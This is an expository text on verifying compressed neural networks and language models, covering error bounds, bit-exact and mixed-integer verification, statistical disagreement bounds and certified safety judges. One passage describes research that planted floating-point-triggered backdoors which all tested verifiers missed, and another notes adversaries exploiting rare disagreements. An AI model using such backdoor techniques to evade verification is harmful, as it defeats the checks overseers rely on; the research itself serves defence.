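Pruning can change attention much more than rounding does. If pruning sets all of a head's query and key weights to zero, every attention score is the same, whatever the input. Softmax then gives each of the n tokens a weight of 1/n, and if the value and output weights remain, the head outputs the average of the values. A head that used to put 98% of its attention on one of 100 tokens now puts 1% there, so its output can change by up to 97% of the largest distance between two value vectors.

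Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed attention heads from GPT-2 small without retraining it, choosing either the heads with the smallest query weights or heads at random. They measured the spread of attention by its entropy, which is 0 if one token gets all the attention and ln n if n tokens share it equally. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better.

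| Heads removed | Entropy, smallest first | Entropy, random | Perplexity, smallest first | Perplexity, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.01 | 2.01 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 30% | 2.71 | 2.60 | 23.4 | 140.1 |
| 50% | 3.14 | 3.39 | 41.2 | 140.7 |
| 70% | 3.56 | 3.54 | 83.8 | 538.4 |

At 70% pruning, the number of tokens over which a head effectively spreads its attention rose from about 11 to about 50. These averages include the removed heads, which attend uniformly by construction, so the rise doesn't show that the surviving heads became less focused. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also zeroed the removed heads' value and output weights, so those heads add nothing to the layer's output. The two choices of which heads to remove gave almost the same entropy at 70%, but one model's perplexity was more than six times the other's.

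Removing MLP neurons can do more damage with less visible effect on attention. In one test, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and John then gave someone a drink, and it must name Mary as the recipient. Removing 30% of the neurons by weight size raised the entropy by only 0.17 but cut accuracy from 94.8% to 17.7%. The 26 heads known to perform the task kept their weights but received altered inputs from earlier layers, and one head that normally copies the right name gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name.

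### Adding up the layers

To bound the error at the model's output, a verifier has to account for both the new error in each layer and the growth of errors from earlier layers. Suppose each compressed layer can magnify a difference in its input by at most K, and differs from the parent's layer by at most e when both receive the same input. If E_i is the error after i layers, then:

- E_{i+1} ≤ K × E_i + e

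Starting from zero, the error is at most e after one layer, Ke + e after two and K²e + Ke + e after three. For L layers, the sum is:

- E_L ≤ e × (K^L − 1) / (K − 1)

With K = 2 and L = 12, the bound is 4,095e. To keep the final error below 0.5, each layer would have to be accurate to about 0.0001. With K = 1.1 the bound is 21e, and with K = 1 the errors add up to 12e. When K = 2, the first layer's error accounts for 2,048e, half of the total, so extra precision tightens the bound most in the early layers.

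Rounding the residual stream after every layer can cause large errors even when the layers don't magnify them. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives an example in which each of D layers adds 1/D to a number that starts at 0, so the exact result is 1. With 100 layers and rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.1, each addition of 0.01 is lost and the result stays at 0. If the program instead carries each rounding remainder forward to the next layer, the final error is at most 0.05, however many layers there are.

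### BlockCert

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, proved the general form of the layer bound in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer. If block i adds an error of at most e_i and magnifies differences by at most K_i, then:

- final error ≤ Σ_i e_i × (product of K_j over all later blocks j)

The theorem requires each e_i to hold for every possible input to the block, but BlockCert measures e_i only on a set of prompts. It records the inputs and outputs of each block, runs a replacement block on the same inputs and saves the largest difference. These measurements go into a file with hashes of the data, which Andric calls a certificate, so that others can rerun the calculation and confirm the numbers. The Lean proof shows that the final bound follows from its assumptions, but the measurements support those assumptions only for the recorded prompts, and a new prompt could produce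 a larger error in any block.

Andric tested the method on TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks, using ten prompts with 251 tokens in total. The replacement blocks copy the original weights, so the test involves no compression, and the errors come only from numerical differences between two implementations. For the five blocks Andric lists, the largest errors range from 0.002 to 0.041. The perplexities of the original model and the one made entirely of replacement blocks differed by at most 0.00006.

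The amplification constants are far less favourable. Attention's Lipschitz constants are large, and for the five listed blocks the bounds on K lie between 160,000 and 600,000. An error of 0.002 in the first block, passed through the other four, would give a bound of about 6 × 10¹⁸, whereas the largest difference Andric measured anywhere in the model was 2.13. Part of each constant also holds only within a distance of 1 from a reference input, so it would not apply to errors near the size of that bound.

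For a quantised model, the differences between the original and quantised weights give a proved error bound for each linear layer, so the main obstacle to a useful overall bound is K. One of Andric's experiments gives a rough idea of how much amplification occurs in practice. Scaling the MLP output in TinyLlama's block 15 to about a third of its size changed that block's output by up to 4.26 and the final hidden state by up to 42.23. This is about a tenfold increase over six blocks, or a factor of about 1.5 per block, but it too was measured on recorded prompts and doesn't limit the amplification on others.

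## Whether a smaller or simpler model is easier to verify

Because it is so hard to prove that a compressed model stays close to the original, developers might skip the comparison and verify only the compressed model, since that is the one people will use. The argument is that fewer parameters leave fewer cases to check, so a proof takes less computation. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) made this argument for small image classifiers in *Verification of Neural Networks: Enhancing Scalability through Pruning* and tested it with three verifiers.

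### Fewer weights or fewer cases

Guidotti and colleagues trained two ReLU networks on handwritten digits, removed either whole neurons or individual weights, and retrained the pruned networks. Three verifiers had ten minutes per question to determine whether pixel changes of up to 0.1 could change a network's answer. The table counts the questions they settled.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Settled, of 59 |
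|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller original | 112 | 52,896 | 0 |
| 90% of weights removed | 112 | 5,290 | 27 |
| 75% of neurons removed | 27 | 9,624 | 54 |
| Larger original | 224 | 110,912 | 0 |
| 90% of weights removed | 224 | 11,091 | 9 |
| 80% of neurons removed | 44 | 19,256 | 51 |

Pruning helped in every row, but the number of weights was a poor predictor of how hard a network was to verify. The weight-pruned networks had little more than half as many weights as the neuron-pruned ones, yet the verifiers settled far fewer questions about them. The number of cases a verifier may have to check depends on how many ReLUs are undecided, and deleting a weight usually leaves the ReLU in place. With 27 neurons there are at most 2²⁷ cases, or about 134 million, and with 112 there are up to 2¹¹².

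For a verifier that only propagates bounds, the number of weights matters more, because most of its work is multiplication. One such tool took 2.12 seconds per query on the smaller original network, 0.40 on the neuron-pruned version and 0.23 on the weight-pruned one. Sparse matrices also caused numerical problems in Marabou, which sometimes reported immediately that no adversarial image existed. Guidotti and colleagues excluded those results.

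Verification that takes less computation does not always certify more inputs. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, tested nine published networks from which other researchers had removed the smallest 10% to 90% of the weights, and found them no easier to certify than the original. Their own method chooses the new weights by linear programming. For each layer, it minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values while keeping every ReLU on the same side of zero and every answer unchanged on a set of validation images. For a network with eight layers of 200 neurons, this raised the share of test images certified against pixel changes of up to 0.01 from 22.5% to 80%.

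### Exact arithmetic in few bits

Quantisation keeps all the neurons and can increase the number of cases a verifier must consider. ReLU over real numbers has two linear pieces, but in a network that computes with k-bit integers, a neuron's output is a step function with up to 2^k flat steps (64 for 6 bits). Linear programming, which many ReLU verifiers rely on, works badly on step functions. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) instead uses bit-exact verification, which translates the whole network, including its rounding, into a formula about individual bits. A solver then searches for an input that violates the property.

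"Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks" proves that verifying a quantized network against bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The corresponding problem for ReLU networks over real numbers is only NP-complete, and most researchers believe that PSPACE contains harder problems than NP.

The proof starts from statements such as "for every x there is a y that makes this formula true", where x and y are each true or false. A solution is a table that gives a y for each x. With n "for every" variables, the table has 2ⁿ entries, and the construction packs them into one number with 2ⁿ bits. The description of the network stays short because writing down the width 2ⁿ takes only about n bits.

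The theorem therefore has little bearing on 4-bit or 8-bit networks. At a fixed bit width, a counterexample is short and can be confirmed by running the network once, so the search for one is in NP, as it is over real numbers. Henzinger and colleagues also point out that their proof uses a richer language for properties than most verification tasks need. For transformers with unlimited input length, Sälzer and colleagues showed that fixed-width arithmetic even makes an otherwise undecidable problem decidable.

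Bit-exact verification has worked on small networks. Henzinger and colleagues tested a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters. Their method settled all 99 questions at the smallest of four radii and 54 of 97 at the largest. An earlier encoding with the same solver settled 92 at the smallest and 1 at the largest. Most of the gain came from using interval bounds to rule out parts of the activation function that a neuron could not reach. Without that step, the method settled 88 questions across all radii instead of 318. Using fewer bits for the variables in the formula made almost no difference.

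### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

A bit-exact proof applies to the program that runs. Most other proofs assume real numbers, while the program uses floating-point numbers and rounds after each operation. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Both equal 1 over the real numbers, so the two computations are equivalent in a proof that assumes real numbers.

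Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such discrepancies to construct adversarial images for networks that a verifier had certified as robust. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, planted neurons that compute sums like the one above and change the network's answer when the result indicates a particular precision or order of addition. With the same processor type and software library, one of their digit classifiers correctly classified 98.11% of images when it processed ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed the precision-triggered backdoor and the hardest of the order-triggered ones, although that order-triggered backdoor never activated in the environments they tried.

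Szász and colleagues designed these networks to deceive verifiers. In an ordinary network, a proof over real numbers still holds for the program if the certified margin is larger than the total rounding error, but checking this requires a bound on that error. If the order of operations, the precision and the rounding rule are fixed and known, interval propagation that follows the same steps is sound for the program. Szász and colleagues expect practical verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind.

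Integer arithmetic makes these assumptions easier to meet, because the order of addition does not affect an integer sum unless a number overflows. A quantised model gets this benefit only if it also computes with integers. Many language models store their weights in four bits but convert them back to floating point before multiplying.

### Sparsemax and exact verification

Replacing a difficult operation can help more than removing parameters. Sparsemax, a substitute for softmax, subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to 0, with τ chosen so that the weights sum to 1. For the scores 1, 0.6 and −0.5, the threshold is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. To find τ, the program sorts the scores, determines how many keys s receive a positive weight, and computes:

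- τ = (sum of the s highest scores − 1) / s

Sparsemax attention has no exponentials, so a solver can represent every step exactly. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) does this with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A grid of 0–1 variables encodes the sorted order, and a list of 0–1 variables marks the keys with positive weight. The products of queries and keys, and of weights and values, remain as quadratic constraints. The solver then searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's answer. If it finishes, the result is the model's exact robustness rather than a lower bound.

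Those constraints limit the method to small models. Liao and colleagues verified a one-layer transformer with two heads that warns drivers when a car is about to leave its lane. The model reads ten time steps, and the verification allowed only the last to change. The problem still had about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables. Solving it took an average of 2,367 seconds on five inputs. Tighter bounds and a staged search reduced the average to 223 seconds. As in many earlier experiments, the model's LayerNorm omitted division by the standard deviation.

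Sparsemax did not reduce accuracy on this task, scoring 98.3% compared with 98.0% for softmax. The transformers could be verified exactly, but that did not make them robust. At a radius of 0.01, the verifier proved robustness in 69 of 100 tests on transformers, compared with all 100 tests on MLPs of similar size.

### Verifiable Transformers

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) removed operations that are hard to verify from a model the size of GPT-2 small. The starting model used sparsemax instead of softmax and the piecewise-linear LeakyReLU instead of GELU. Over 5,000 further training steps, Somani replaced the input-dependent divisor in all 25 LayerNorms with a fixed number, which made each LayerNorm an affine map that can be merged into the next layer. This raised the model's loss on web text by only 0.0087, to 3.2056. A model with softmax, GELU and LayerNorm had a loss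 of 3.1340, so the three replacements together raised the loss by about 0.07.

Somani measured the benefit on a much smaller model, with about 8,000 parameters. He counted the assertions (individual constraints) the solver received for each circuit edge, which is a connection between two components. BandNorm, in the first row, is a piecewise-linear substitute for LayerNorm.

| Version | Assertions per edge | Learned query–key products | Fully verified |
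|---|---|---|---|
| BandNorm | About 113,000 | Yes | No |
| No normalisation | About 66,000 | Yes | Yes |
| No normalisation, programmed attention | About 31,000 | No | Yes |

The first two rows use the same five-edge circuit, but the third uses a different one, so the last reduction is only a rough comparison. In the third version, a short program sets the attention pattern from the tokens and their positions, so for any given prompt the attention weights are constants and the head is linear.

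At GPT-2 scale, Somani first looked for circuits that the model had already learned. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. A 17-edge circuit did this correctly on 511 of 512 new prompts. A similar task required choosing between square and curly brackets. Sparse circuits scored 247 and then 255 out of 256 on new prompts. The only bracket circuit that passed its test, on 512 prompts, had 340 edges and used all 144 attention heads. Both tasks require the same algorithm, so the difference seems to come from how the model distributes the two behaviours rather than from their complexity.

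Somani therefore built a circuit for the quotation task. An attention head received a program, and training adjusted only the value and output matrices of programmed heads while every other parameter stayed frozen. The final circuit has three edges, from the embedding to the first MLP, from there to the programmed head, and from the head to the logits. The verifier proved four properties on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts in 66.6 seconds:

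- The circuit chooses the same quotation mark as a reference program.
- Changes to irrelevant text do not affect the choice.
- Removing any edge changes the choice on some prompts.
- The choice survives any change of up to 0.01 in each coordinate of the final residual vector.

Most of this work was evaluating the circuit on each prompt with exact fractions, and the solver's search took no measurable time. Only the last property covers infinitely many cases, and it concerns a vector with just one affine map left to pass through.

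The proof thus covers part of a rebuilt model, on a finite list of inputs. Somani does not claim that the original model used this circuit, and a solver found that the circuit fails on an input outside the list. Even on the list, the full model has another way to reach the answer. It still picked the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts when the two heads chosen for programming were switched off. The proof also concerns exact fractions, so the same gap between mathematics and floating-point programs applies.

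### Meeting a specification without matching the parent

A compressed model can satisfy a specification that its parent violates. Baninajjar and colleagues ran an exact verifier on a digit classifier with two layers of 50 neurons and on its sparse version. For each of 200 images and each of the nine wrong digits, they checked whether a small change to the image could make the wrong digit outrank the right one. In 269 of the 1,800 cases, the verifier proved that this was impossible in the sparse network but possible in the parent.

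In those cases, verification succeeds against the specification but fails against the parent, because the two networks must rank a pair of digits differently somewhere in the region, and that difference is an improvement over the parent.

These cases also complicate the argument for compressing first, because some of the extra certificates exist because the network became more robust, not because the proof became easier. In another 927 cases, the verifier timed out on the parent but proved the sparse network robust, so the two effects can't be separated.

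The 2ε margin rule can also extend a proof about a pruned network to its parent, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*. But establishing ε requires comparing the two networks, which compressing first was supposed to avoid.

Counterexamples carry over more easily, because running the original network once is enough to check a candidate. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) describes a search that uses a pruned network to find adversarial inputs for the original. In most cases this was faster than searching the original directly, even when the pruned network's accuracy was close to that of random guessing.

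### Reusing the parent's proof

Developers who have already verified the parent against a specification may not have to start again with the compressed model. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) reuses parts of the parent's proof. Its verifier assumes that certain ReLUs are on or off until a violation of the specification becomes impossible, then drops every assumption it did not need. The remaining assumptions form a minimal unsatisfiable core, meaning that together they rule out a violation, but would no longer do so if any one were removed.

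Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, the output is the first minus the second, and the specification requires an output below 0.4. The true output is always 0, but linear bounds allow up to 0.5, so they cannot prove the specification. If the first neuron is off, its value is 0 and the second is at least 0, so the output cannot be positive. If the first neuron is on, its value is x and the second is at least x, so again the output cannot be positive. The proof needs only these two cases, and neither assumes whether the second neuron is on or off.

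Suppose that quantisation changes the second neuron's output weight from −1 to −0.9. With the first neuron on, the output is at most 0.1, so both cores still hold. If pruning deletes that weight instead, the output can reach 1. The core with the first neuron off still holds, but the other fails. The verifier rechecks every core on the compressed model and searches further wherever one fails, so an outdated core slows verification but cannot produce a false proof.

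Li and Li measured the share of each parent proof's cores that remained valid. For quantised versions of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, all cores remained valid in 17.4% of cases, and at least 95% but not all did in another 76.8%. For digit classifiers with 20% of their connections pruned, at least 80% of the cores remained valid in only 47.2% of cases, and fewer than 20% did in 16.7%. Reuse made verification on average 14.1 times faster for the quantised networks and 9.2 times faster for the pruned ones, compared with Li and Li's own basic solver and excluding cases in which both methods ran out of time.

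The proposed explanation is that quantisation largely preserves which ReLUs are on and off, while pruning can disrupt the relationships between neurons. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it separately from other factors, because the quantised and pruned networks also differed in task, size and specification. The encoding applies quantisation only to the weights and biases and keeps real-number arithmetic between layers. The reused proofs therefore do not cover the rounding of intermediate values, which bit-exact verification does cover.

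## Statistical guarantees for compressed language models

None of the methods described so far can prove, over a useful domain, that a compressed language model of ordinary size agrees with the original. Layer-wise error bounds grow too quickly with depth, and differential verifiers can't handle attention. Random sampling avoids both problems because it uses only the models' outputs. Developers run both models on randomly drawn inputs, count the disagreements and infer an upper bound on how often they disagree. Like SimCert's guarantee, this bound covers only a share of inputs, but the inputs can be real text instead of points in a box.

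### Counting disagreements

Suppose the two models disagree on a share p of all inputs. The chance that n independent random inputs, or probes, reveal no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is greater than 1 − η^(1/n), this chance is below η. After n probes without a disagreement, we can therefore state with confidence 1 − η:

- disagreement rate ≤ 1 − η^(1/n)

For 8,192 probes with no disagreements and η = 0.05, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 0.037%. At this confidence the formula is close to 3/n for n probes, so establishing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million probes with no disagreements. If the models disagree on any probes, an exact binomial calculation (the Clopper–Pearson bound) replaces the formula. For example, four disagreements in 8,192 probes give a limit of about 0.11%. The limit does not depend on the size of the models or the compression method,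 and the inputs need no labels because the test only compares the two models' answers.

A low rate of disagreement per token can still change many answers. Suppose that at each token, given the same preceding text, the compressed model has a 0.12% chance of choosing a different token from its parent. By the union bound, the chance of at least one difference in a 500-token answer is at most 500 × 0.12%, or 60%. If the differences were independent, the chance would be about 45%. A changed token may be a harmless synonym, or it may change the meaning of the rest of the answer.

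To limit changes to 1% of 500-token answers using the union bound, developers must show that the per-token rate is at most 0.002%, which takes about 150,000 independent probes. They can instead compare whole answers, and 299 independent answers without a difference are enough. Those answers also contain about 150,000 tokens, but the tokens within each answer don't have to be independent.

The guarantee requires future inputs to come from the same distribution as the probes, so probes from an encyclopaedia give no guarantee for computer code. The developers must also choose both models before they draw the probes. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) show why with an experiment in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*. They tried 256 combinations of bit widths for weights, activations, keys and values on each of three small models that predict text character by character.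 For each model, they kept the 18 to 29 that gave the same four-character continuations as the 16-bit version on 256 passages of Shakespeare.

Applying the formula to those 256 passages would give a limit of 1.16%. But on 8,192 fresh passages, at least one of the chosen combinations disagreed with the 16-bit version in 1.18% to 1.55% of cases. The three valid limits, computed from the fresh passages, ranged from 1.47% to 1.87%, all above the 1% target that Eamaz and Soltanalian had set in advance.

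### Why a short description helps

When developers use one sample both to choose a model and to evaluate it, a bound has to allow for the chance that the chosen model fits the sample by luck. PAC-Bayes bounds do this with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible model before anyone sees the data. A model whose description takes B bits can receive a probability of 2^−B. If the loss on each input lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − η over a sample of m independent inputs, every model satisfies:

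- average loss on new inputs ≤ average loss on the sample + √((B ln 2 + ln(1/η)) / 2m)

At most 2^B models have descriptions of B bits, so when B is small, few models could fit the sample by luck. With 10,000 inputs and η = 0.05, a 1,000-bit description adds a penalty of 0.19 to the bound, and a 100-bit description adds 0.06. Compression therefore tightens the bound if it reduces the penalty by more than it raises the loss on the sample.

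The description of a model can be an ordinary file. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains that the size of the stored model gives an upper limit on its complexity, and that bounds of this kind apply to the deterministic networks people use in practice. The bound covers only the model reconstructed from the file. For example, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that a bound published for LLaMA-2 covers its 2-bit versions, not the original models.

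*Requential Coding* (2026) describes a model through training data that models generate themselves. For a fixed amount of real data, the resulting bounds tighten as models grow. Bounds from an idealised form of 4-bit quantisation are competitive only for small models trained on a lot of data.

All these bounds limit a model's loss and not its disagreement with a parent.

### Grouping implementations that behave alike

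A description in bits includes details that have no effect on behaviour, since two sets of weights may produce the same answers after rounding. Answers may also change with the precision of the key–value cache, even when the weights stay the same. Eamaz and Soltanalian therefore treat the weights, scales and rounding rules together as an implementation. They group all implementations that have the same loss on every input in the domain, then add up the prior probabilities in the group. The bound depends on this total rather than the probability of a single implementation.

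In the smallest example, three implementations differ only in their weights, which are (−1, −1, +1), (−1, +1, +1) and (+1, −1, +1). Each has a prior probability of 1/3. If the first two have the same loss on every input, they form a group with probability 2/3. Describing one implementation takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, while describing the group takes log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits, so grouping shortens the description by exactly one bit.

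The effect on the bound is easiest to see when the loss on the sample is zero. If the group has prior probability q, Eamaz and Soltanalian's theorem gives:

- average loss on new inputs ≤ 1 − (ηq)^(1/m)

When q = 1, this is the sampling bound given above. With 512 inputs and η = 0.05, raising q from 1/3 to 2/3 lowers the limit from 0.80% to 0.66%.

Finding every member of a group is infeasible for a large model, but any subset of known members gives a valid but weaker bound. For a four-layer model with 9,472 parameters, grouping saved about 3,200 of 53,600 bits and lowered the certified loss from 0.633 to 0.602 bits per prediction. The model's loss on separate test data was only 0.089. On Shakespeare, grouping tightened the bounds by 0.5% to 1.3%. For the last MLP of GPT-2 small, it saved less than 0.0003% of the description. If developers identify a group only from its behaviour on a sample,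 they need fresh probes to confirm it, and the penalty for this check can exceed the saving.

### Limiting the damage relative to the parent

A second result in the paper compares a compressed model with a fixed reference, which can be its parent. For each input, Eamaz and Soltanalian define:

- damage = compressed model's loss − reference model's loss, or 0 if the difference is negative

If compression raises the loss by 1 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average loss does not change, but the average damage, which counts only the increases, is 0.5. The PAC-Bayes bound on the damage limits its average on new inputs, and therefore how far the average loss can rise. The bound holds for all candidate models at once, so developers can choose the smallest one whose bound is within a set limit.

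Eamaz and Soltanalian tested this on GPT-2 small, with the 32-bit model as the reference. They reduced the MLP weights in three of the twelve blocks to two or three possible values and sampled 4,096 entries from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured log loss in nats, capped at 10 per token. The best certified limits were 0.60 nats of damage per token with two values and 0.46 with three. On separate entries, the measured damage was 0.49 and 0.36, so the bounds are fairly tight. They still allow a serious loss of quality, since a rise of 0.60 nats in the average loss would multiply perplexity by about 1.8.

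### Edits to the output head

The paper's largest experiments concern the output head, or unembedding matrix. Suppose developers may flip the signs of three weights in each of two rows, each weight has size 0.1, and the matching entries of the vector the matrix multiplies never exceed 0.5 in size. Each flip changes a weight by 0.2 and that row's logit by at most 0.1. Three flips per row can shrink the gap between the two logits by at most 0.6, so a margin above 0.6 is safe against all 64 combinations of flips. Setting a weight to zero changes it by half as much as flipping it, so the same margin also covers pruning these weights.

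Eamaz and Soltanalian checked every margin for a version of GPT-2 with a binary output head on 23,735 WikiText contexts. They certified deductively, without probes, that any combination of 50,623 sign flips leaves every prediction on those contexts unchanged. The head predicted the wrong next token in 83% of contexts. Quantising the cache changed the margins, and only 38,783 of the flips remained certified across all five cache settings they tried.

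For larger models, the weights were chosen on one sample of WikiText and tested on 8,192 fresh passages. A passage fails if any permitted combination of edits changes any of eight predictions, four on the real text and four as the model generates its own continuation.

| Model | Cache | Editable weights | Failed passages | Limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8-bit keys, 8-bit values | 27,550 | 4 | 0.217% |
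| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8-bit keys, 4-bit values | 27,550 | 6 | 0.260% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 8-bit keys, 8-bit values | 21,874 | 0 | 0.121% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 8-bit keys, 4-bit values | 21,874 | 7 | 0.292% |

The limit for zero failures is 0.121% instead of 0.037% because 168 statistical statements about the experiment must all be true at once, with a joint confidence of about 99.2%, so each is allotted only a small part of the permitted error.

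The reference in every row is the same quantised model with the same cache setting and an unedited 8-bit output head, not the full-precision parent. For OLMoE, quantising the cache had already changed 2.2% of next-token predictions with 8-bit values and 5.4% with 4-bit values, compared with a 16-bit cache. These measured changes are 10 and 20 times larger than the certified limits, even though each limit covers eight predictions at a time. The certificates show that certain further edits are nearly harmless, but they do not cover the earlier compression.

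The limits also don't carry over directly to long answers. A 500-token answer contains 125 stretches of four tokens, so the union bound with a limit of 0.121% would allow changes in 15% of answers. Even that figure assumes every stretch follows a random passage of WikiText, whereas most of a long answer follows text the model wrote.

### Certified judges

A language-model judge reads a prompt and a response and decides whether the response is safe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies an upper bound on how often such a judge is wrong. The judges are published safety classifiers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a sample of labelled examples. The original weights are fixed before the sample is drawn, so only the fine-tuned update counts towards the description length. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds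 for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same idea for models trained by reinforcement learning.

LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, produces updates of 0.8 to 28 million bits in the tests on the largest dataset. Lamb and colleagues' method, LoRA-GT, can use a single learned number per layer. For a model with 32 layers, storing these numbers at 2 bits each takes 64 bits. LoRA-GT also stores one 16-bit scale shared by all layers, for a total of 80 bits. With a separate scale for each layer, the total would be 576 bits. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, with bounds at 95% confidence.

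| Dataset | Labelled examples | LoRA error | LoRA bound | LoRA-GT error | LoRA-GT bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9.7% | 100% | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 10.7% | 100% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 11.2% | 100% | 15.1% | 17.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.1% | 100% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

The judge with the useful guarantee makes more mistakes than the one without it. Most of the extra mistakes come from restricting the update to so few numbers rather than from rounding them. Heavier quantisation helps most when examples are scarce. Averaged over the five models, 2 bits gave the best bounds on the two smaller datasets and 4 bits on the two larger ones, where the extra mistakes caused by rounding outweigh the smaller benefit of a shorter description.

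The simple alternative is to hold back some labelled examples and use them as fresh probes. Lamb and colleagues found that this gave tighter bounds than PAC-Bayes once they held back about 10% of the data on the two smallest datasets, or 1% on Aegis. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when labels are too scarce to hold any back. It has little advantage over fresh probes for checking a compressed model against its parent, because that comparison needs no labels.

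Compressing the generator, the model whose responses a judge evaluates, can also invalidate the judge's certificate. The bound assumes a fixed generator, and compression changes the generator's responses, so developers must recompute the bound with labelled responses from the compressed version.

### Disagreement that averages hide

The gap between accuracy and agreement in small pruned classifiers also appears in larger models. *Before the Flip* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) found that quantising a model that answers questions about images to 4 bits changed 265 of 9,000 answers, or 2.9%, but barely affected accuracy. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates such changes into "leapfrogs", where only the compressed model is right, and "drops", where only the original is right. KL divergence, a common measure of the distance between two models' output probabilities, consistently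 predicted how many answers changed, but predicted the balance between leapfrogs and drops only under some conditions.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses the observed rates at which answers change between two models to certify that the models are equally accurate. Unchanged answers cancel out in the comparison, so the number of changes determines how much the measured difference in accuracy varies by chance.

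Compression affects a model's outputs more on some inputs than on others. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites evidence that quantisation reduces confidence in the correct answer most where the original model's confidence was already low. *As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) studied pruning by training 30 copies of each pruned and unpruned model and identifying the test examples where the two groups' majority answers differed. In one example, the unpruned models' majority answer was that a description of a woman painting a mural implies that a woman is painting, while the pruned models' majority answer was that the two statements contradict each other.

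The table gives the share of such examples for BERT with the pruning method that preserved overall performance best.

| Weights pruned | Film reviews (IMDB) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 3% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 70% | 13% | 8% |
| 90% | 13% | 13% |
| 99% | 11% | 28% |

With 20% to 50% of the weights removed, average accuracy fell only slightly for most methods, but it fell much more on examples where the models disagreed. Part of this difference comes from how the examples were selected, because two models that disagree can't both be right. Separate evidence suggests that the examples are unusual. In BERT's training data, they made up as much as 80% to 100% of the examples that most influenced learning. They were also longer and harder to read, but only by a few percent. The study covers BERT and an older recurrent network, but no models that generate text.

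### Rare inputs and adversaries

A sampling bound on disagreement counts every changed answer, so answers that compression corrects can't offset those it makes wrong, as they do in average accuracy. Disagreement on several percent of inputs, as in the BERT experiments, would show up quickly. However, the bound doesn't limit how disagreements are distributed. If the overall rate is at most r, the rate within a group that makes up a share s of inputs can be as high as r/s. With r = 0.037%, the models could disagree on 3.7% of inputs in a group that makes up 1% of the total, and on every input in a group that makes up 0.03%.

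Suppose one request in 10,000 concerns a particular drug interaction, and the compressed model gets all of these requests wrong. A sample of 8,192 requests has a 44% chance of containing none of them. The limit of 0.037% would still be correct, because the true rate is 0.01%. Developers have to sample such requests separately to get a guarantee for them. With ten groups, 8,192 requests from each and no disagreements, the limit is 0.065% for every group at a joint confidence of 95%. This works only for groups that developers identify in advance.

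An adversary chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random. A disagreement rate of 0.037% allows 370 disagreements in a million requests, and an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly. The sample can include attacks, as in Lamb and colleagues' tests on Egida, a dataset of attempts to get around a model's safety training. The bound then covers future attacks from the same distribution, but not new attacks designed by someone who has studied the compressed model. Eamaz and Soltanalian similarly state that their method alone does not establish a worst-case margin or robustness to another input distribution. Ruling out a successful attack requires a deductive certificate whose domain includes the attacker's inputs.

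## Proofs built from an understanding of the model

The simplest deductive certificate comes from running the model on every input, which is feasible only for tiny domains. Gross and colleagues use mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that trained networks have learned, to shorten this exhaustive proof into what they call a compact proof. They developed the method on the maximum-finding transformer described earlier. If an attention head attends to the largest number and copies it, a proof can treat many inputs as one case.

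### What a compact proof contains

A compact proof establishes a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all inputs in the domain. It consists of a program that reads the model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number cannot exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, since the argument itself is short. It does not include the time researchers spend studying the model.

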